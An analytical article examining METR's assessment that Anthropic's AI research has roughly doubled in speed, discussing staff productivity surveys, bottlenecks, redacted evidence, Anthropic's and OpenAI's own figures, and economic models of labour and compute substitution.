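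The main estimate also depends on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models are evidence against that reading, but there are few of them, and a benchmark trend is least certain at its most recent end.

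Allowing for all this, most of the METR staff who worked on the project think that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Some of the team disagreed. The result is more persuasive because METR had not expected it. Given diminishing returns and the dependence on growing computing power, METR had thought that a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

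METR also gives reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen again recently, further automation could add to the speed-up, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

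Models now solve so many of the benchmark tasks that the remaining ones separate a good model from a better one less clearly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR published their study, which covered publicly available models, on 20 November.

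### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace. If the speed-up is only 1.3 times, AI adds only about 0.24 times the old pace. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

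METR is confident that training compute does not explain why progress sped up, because training compute did not start growing faster. This is evidence against any theory in which training compute alone sets the pace. It is weaker evidence about the compute used for experiments or the chips that run AI agents, since both could have grown faster without any change in training. Anthropic's combined spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the estimate from its share filing. Some of what looks like a gain from AI labour may therefore come from running more experiments.

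Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

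METR has long been wary of such surveys. In May 2026 it said their worst problem was that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the risk of automated research, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

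Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company need not contradict each other. Suppose labour counts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, as one estimate of development costs suggests, and the two can replace each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Making labour 12 times as productive then multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3, which is close to METR's figure. The match may well be a coincidence, because both inputs are rough, but it shows that scarce computing power could already be offsetting most of the staff's gain.

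The increase from 6 to 12 times is more interesting than either number, because a loop that was gaining strength would produce it, while steady exaggeration by the staff would not. Outsiders don't know how many index points separate the two models. If the newer one is only a few points better, each point now adds far more to research effort than before, and this gain per point is the central quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If the gap is large, the gain per point may not have changed much.

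### The finding on bottlenecks

METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. Many summaries of this statement are broader. METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, "so we are not confident in our current assessment".

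The statement concerns whether progress will continue, and a bottleneck can slow progress without preventing it. Lorica summarises the finding as the stronger claim that there are no obvious bottlenecks to further *acceleration*, and Mowshowitz reads it the same way. METR comes close to this claim elsewhere, but presents faster acceleration only as a risk. It writes that the lack of observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns creates "a significant risk" of even faster acceleration, and warns that it may be missing important bottlenecks.

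The list of four also leaves out the difficulty of judging results, the choice of research directions and the limits on dividing work among many agents, all of which could hold research back. METR gathered some evidence on these. Anthropic's staff told the team that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life". Human judgement is still part of nearly everything METR measured, so a doubling achieved with people in charge cannot show what would happen without them.

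In a 2026 interview study, researchers named computing power as a limit more often than anything else. It came up in 11 interviews, while data came up in 5. This need not conflict with METR's finding. Researchers who wait for chips every week will call them the limit, but research can still get faster each month if the company keeps buying chips and wasting fewer of them. The number of complaints also doesn't measure the size of the problem, because people are more likely to notice a wait for chips than a lack of good ideas.

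### What the redactions hide

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

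Researchers outside the companies need much of this information to calculate the returns to research and how well labour replaces chips. METR had historical data on efficiency, staff numbers, training compute and agents' running costs, so it probably came closer than any other outsider to being able to do these calculations. Readers of the public version cannot do them, see which stages of training sped up, or tell whether a bottleneck looked harmless because it was far away or because Anthropic had found a way round it.

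METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to fit it together, so publishing everything would not have settled the argument. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that disclosing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, although it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

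His argument is reasonable for a training method that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for a figure such as the share of research spending that goes on agents, from which a competitor would learn little about how to build anything. Future assessments may disclose more. In October, separately from the 11-week study, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

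### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's descriptions of its speed-up changed over the autumn. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly increased research speed, but had not doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

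Mowshowitz reports that in September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Later estimates were 1.7 times, published with Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 times, from METR. Part of this rise comes from adding newer models to the same trend, so the estimates are not independent. The August figures may also describe the speed of research rather than the growth of benchmark scores.

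The exact number matters because Anthropic has committed to treating a sufficiently large acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

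Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its main codebase) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise implies for research. Assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, he found that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tried. For example, suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and other work can replace each other moderately well (again an elasticity of 1). Eight times as much code then makes them about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight. If coding took only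 a third of their time, the gain is twofold.

Other METR staff disagree with Kwa, and the obvious weakness in his argument is his assumption about the quality of the code. Suppose instead that every research result needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, each taking half of the time. Even if coding became instant, researchers would produce only twice as many results and twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that they were writing about four times as much code for each result. This can happen when coding becomes so easy that people write code for ideas they would once have dropped. In a discussion of Kwa's argument, one commenter described something similar in product development, where easier coding lets a team test more ideas but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

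The share of Anthropic's AI development tasks that Claude "leads" is a more relevant measure. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also cites the 26% figure. People supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

If that 26% of tasks had taken 26% of the time, and Claude now did them instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74, by Amdahl's law). Work that Claude leads therefore cannot explain most of a doubling. The rest must come from help with work that people still lead, from causes other than AI, or from better rather than faster research. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that assistance matters more than autonomy.

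The commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the same data and concluded that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that later tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter of tasks. But companies usually automate the easiest work first, and Anthropic says Claude is still weak at choosing research directions. Even if Claude's share of the research rose smoothly to 80% or 90%, the last tasks, which matter most for an explosion, could still take a long time to automate.

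### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks than about its overall pace. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

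Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. How much this limits the speed-up depends on how long the interventions take, which OpenAI's figure doesn't measure. If an agent needs 20 minutes of help with a six-hour task, one person could in principle keep 18 agents at work. If it needs three hours, one person can supervise only two. An agent that reliably asked for help when it needed it would also be much easier to supervise than one whose mistakes somebody had to find.

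Naam considers OpenAI's data the best available guide to how AI performs in real research. In September he interpreted the company's series on research tasks as flat. His newer article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete internally at an 80% success rate. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizon trend had predicted. Naam finds a similar contrast in data from Google. He attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks, which have to be neatly defined so that a computer can mark them, unlike most real work.

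This seriously challenges the assumption that benchmark progress is research progress. METR's main finding covers only well-specified tasks, so both could be true. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on those tasks while agents at OpenAI gain much less on messy ones. People who expect judgement to be a bottleneck would predict such a gap.

But internal data have a selection problem too, because researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Suppose that in June researchers delegated only carefully described four-hour tasks, and the agents completed 80% of them. By October the agents complete 95% of such tasks, so researchers also give them an equal number of vague four-hour tasks, and the agents complete 65% of those. The overall success rate is still 80%, even though the agents have improved. To avoid this problem, OpenAI would have to test old and new models on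 the same sample of real tasks.

Five months is also a short period, and data from OpenAI can't rule out a speedup in Anthropic's research. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released any as detailed as OpenAI's. The two companies have published different kinds of evidence, one a trend in overall capability and the other a record of real tasks.

### What a doubling can show about later limits

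A doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the claim that bottlenecks already cancel out the benefits of AI assistance. It is much weaker evidence against bottlenecks that would take effect later, because under most theories of a bottleneck the first doubling is fairly easy.

The table shows the increase in research labour that a company would need to reach each speed-up, for three values of the elasticity of substitution. The figures come from the formula for labour and experiment compute, with equal weights and a fixed amount of experiment compute.

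| Elasticity | Labour needed for 2 times the pace | 3 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 5.8 times | 42 times | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times | 27 times | 300 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times | 16 times | 64 times |

To double its pace, a company needs between four and six times as much labour, depending on which value is right, and nobody can measure the effective labour of a mixed group of people and agents well enough to tell four from six. The values lead to clearly different predictions only as the pace rises further. At the lowest value, a company that had doubled its pace with little difficulty could never double it again without more experiment compute. Its staff might see no sign of this ceiling until they were well past the point that Anthropic has reached.

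Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing throughout the period. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but the ordinary growth continued, and the new pace may depend on it. The trend is therefore good evidence about the existing loop, in which AI systems and new chips arrive together, but weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, which would have to continue with a fixed supply of chips.

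It is also too early to tell a one-off speed-up from a continuing one. Suppose Anthropic used to gain one index point a month and now gains two. Over the next six months it would gain 12 points if the new pace held, about 14 if the pace were on course to double again within a year, and about 10 if it were on course to halve. METR's confidence interval for the present speed-up allows anything from 9 to 17 points, which covers all three cases. After a full year the gains would be 24, 35 and 17 points, and more data should have narrowed the interval. But if the pace had doubled again, Anthropic would by then have made almost three years of progress at its old rate.
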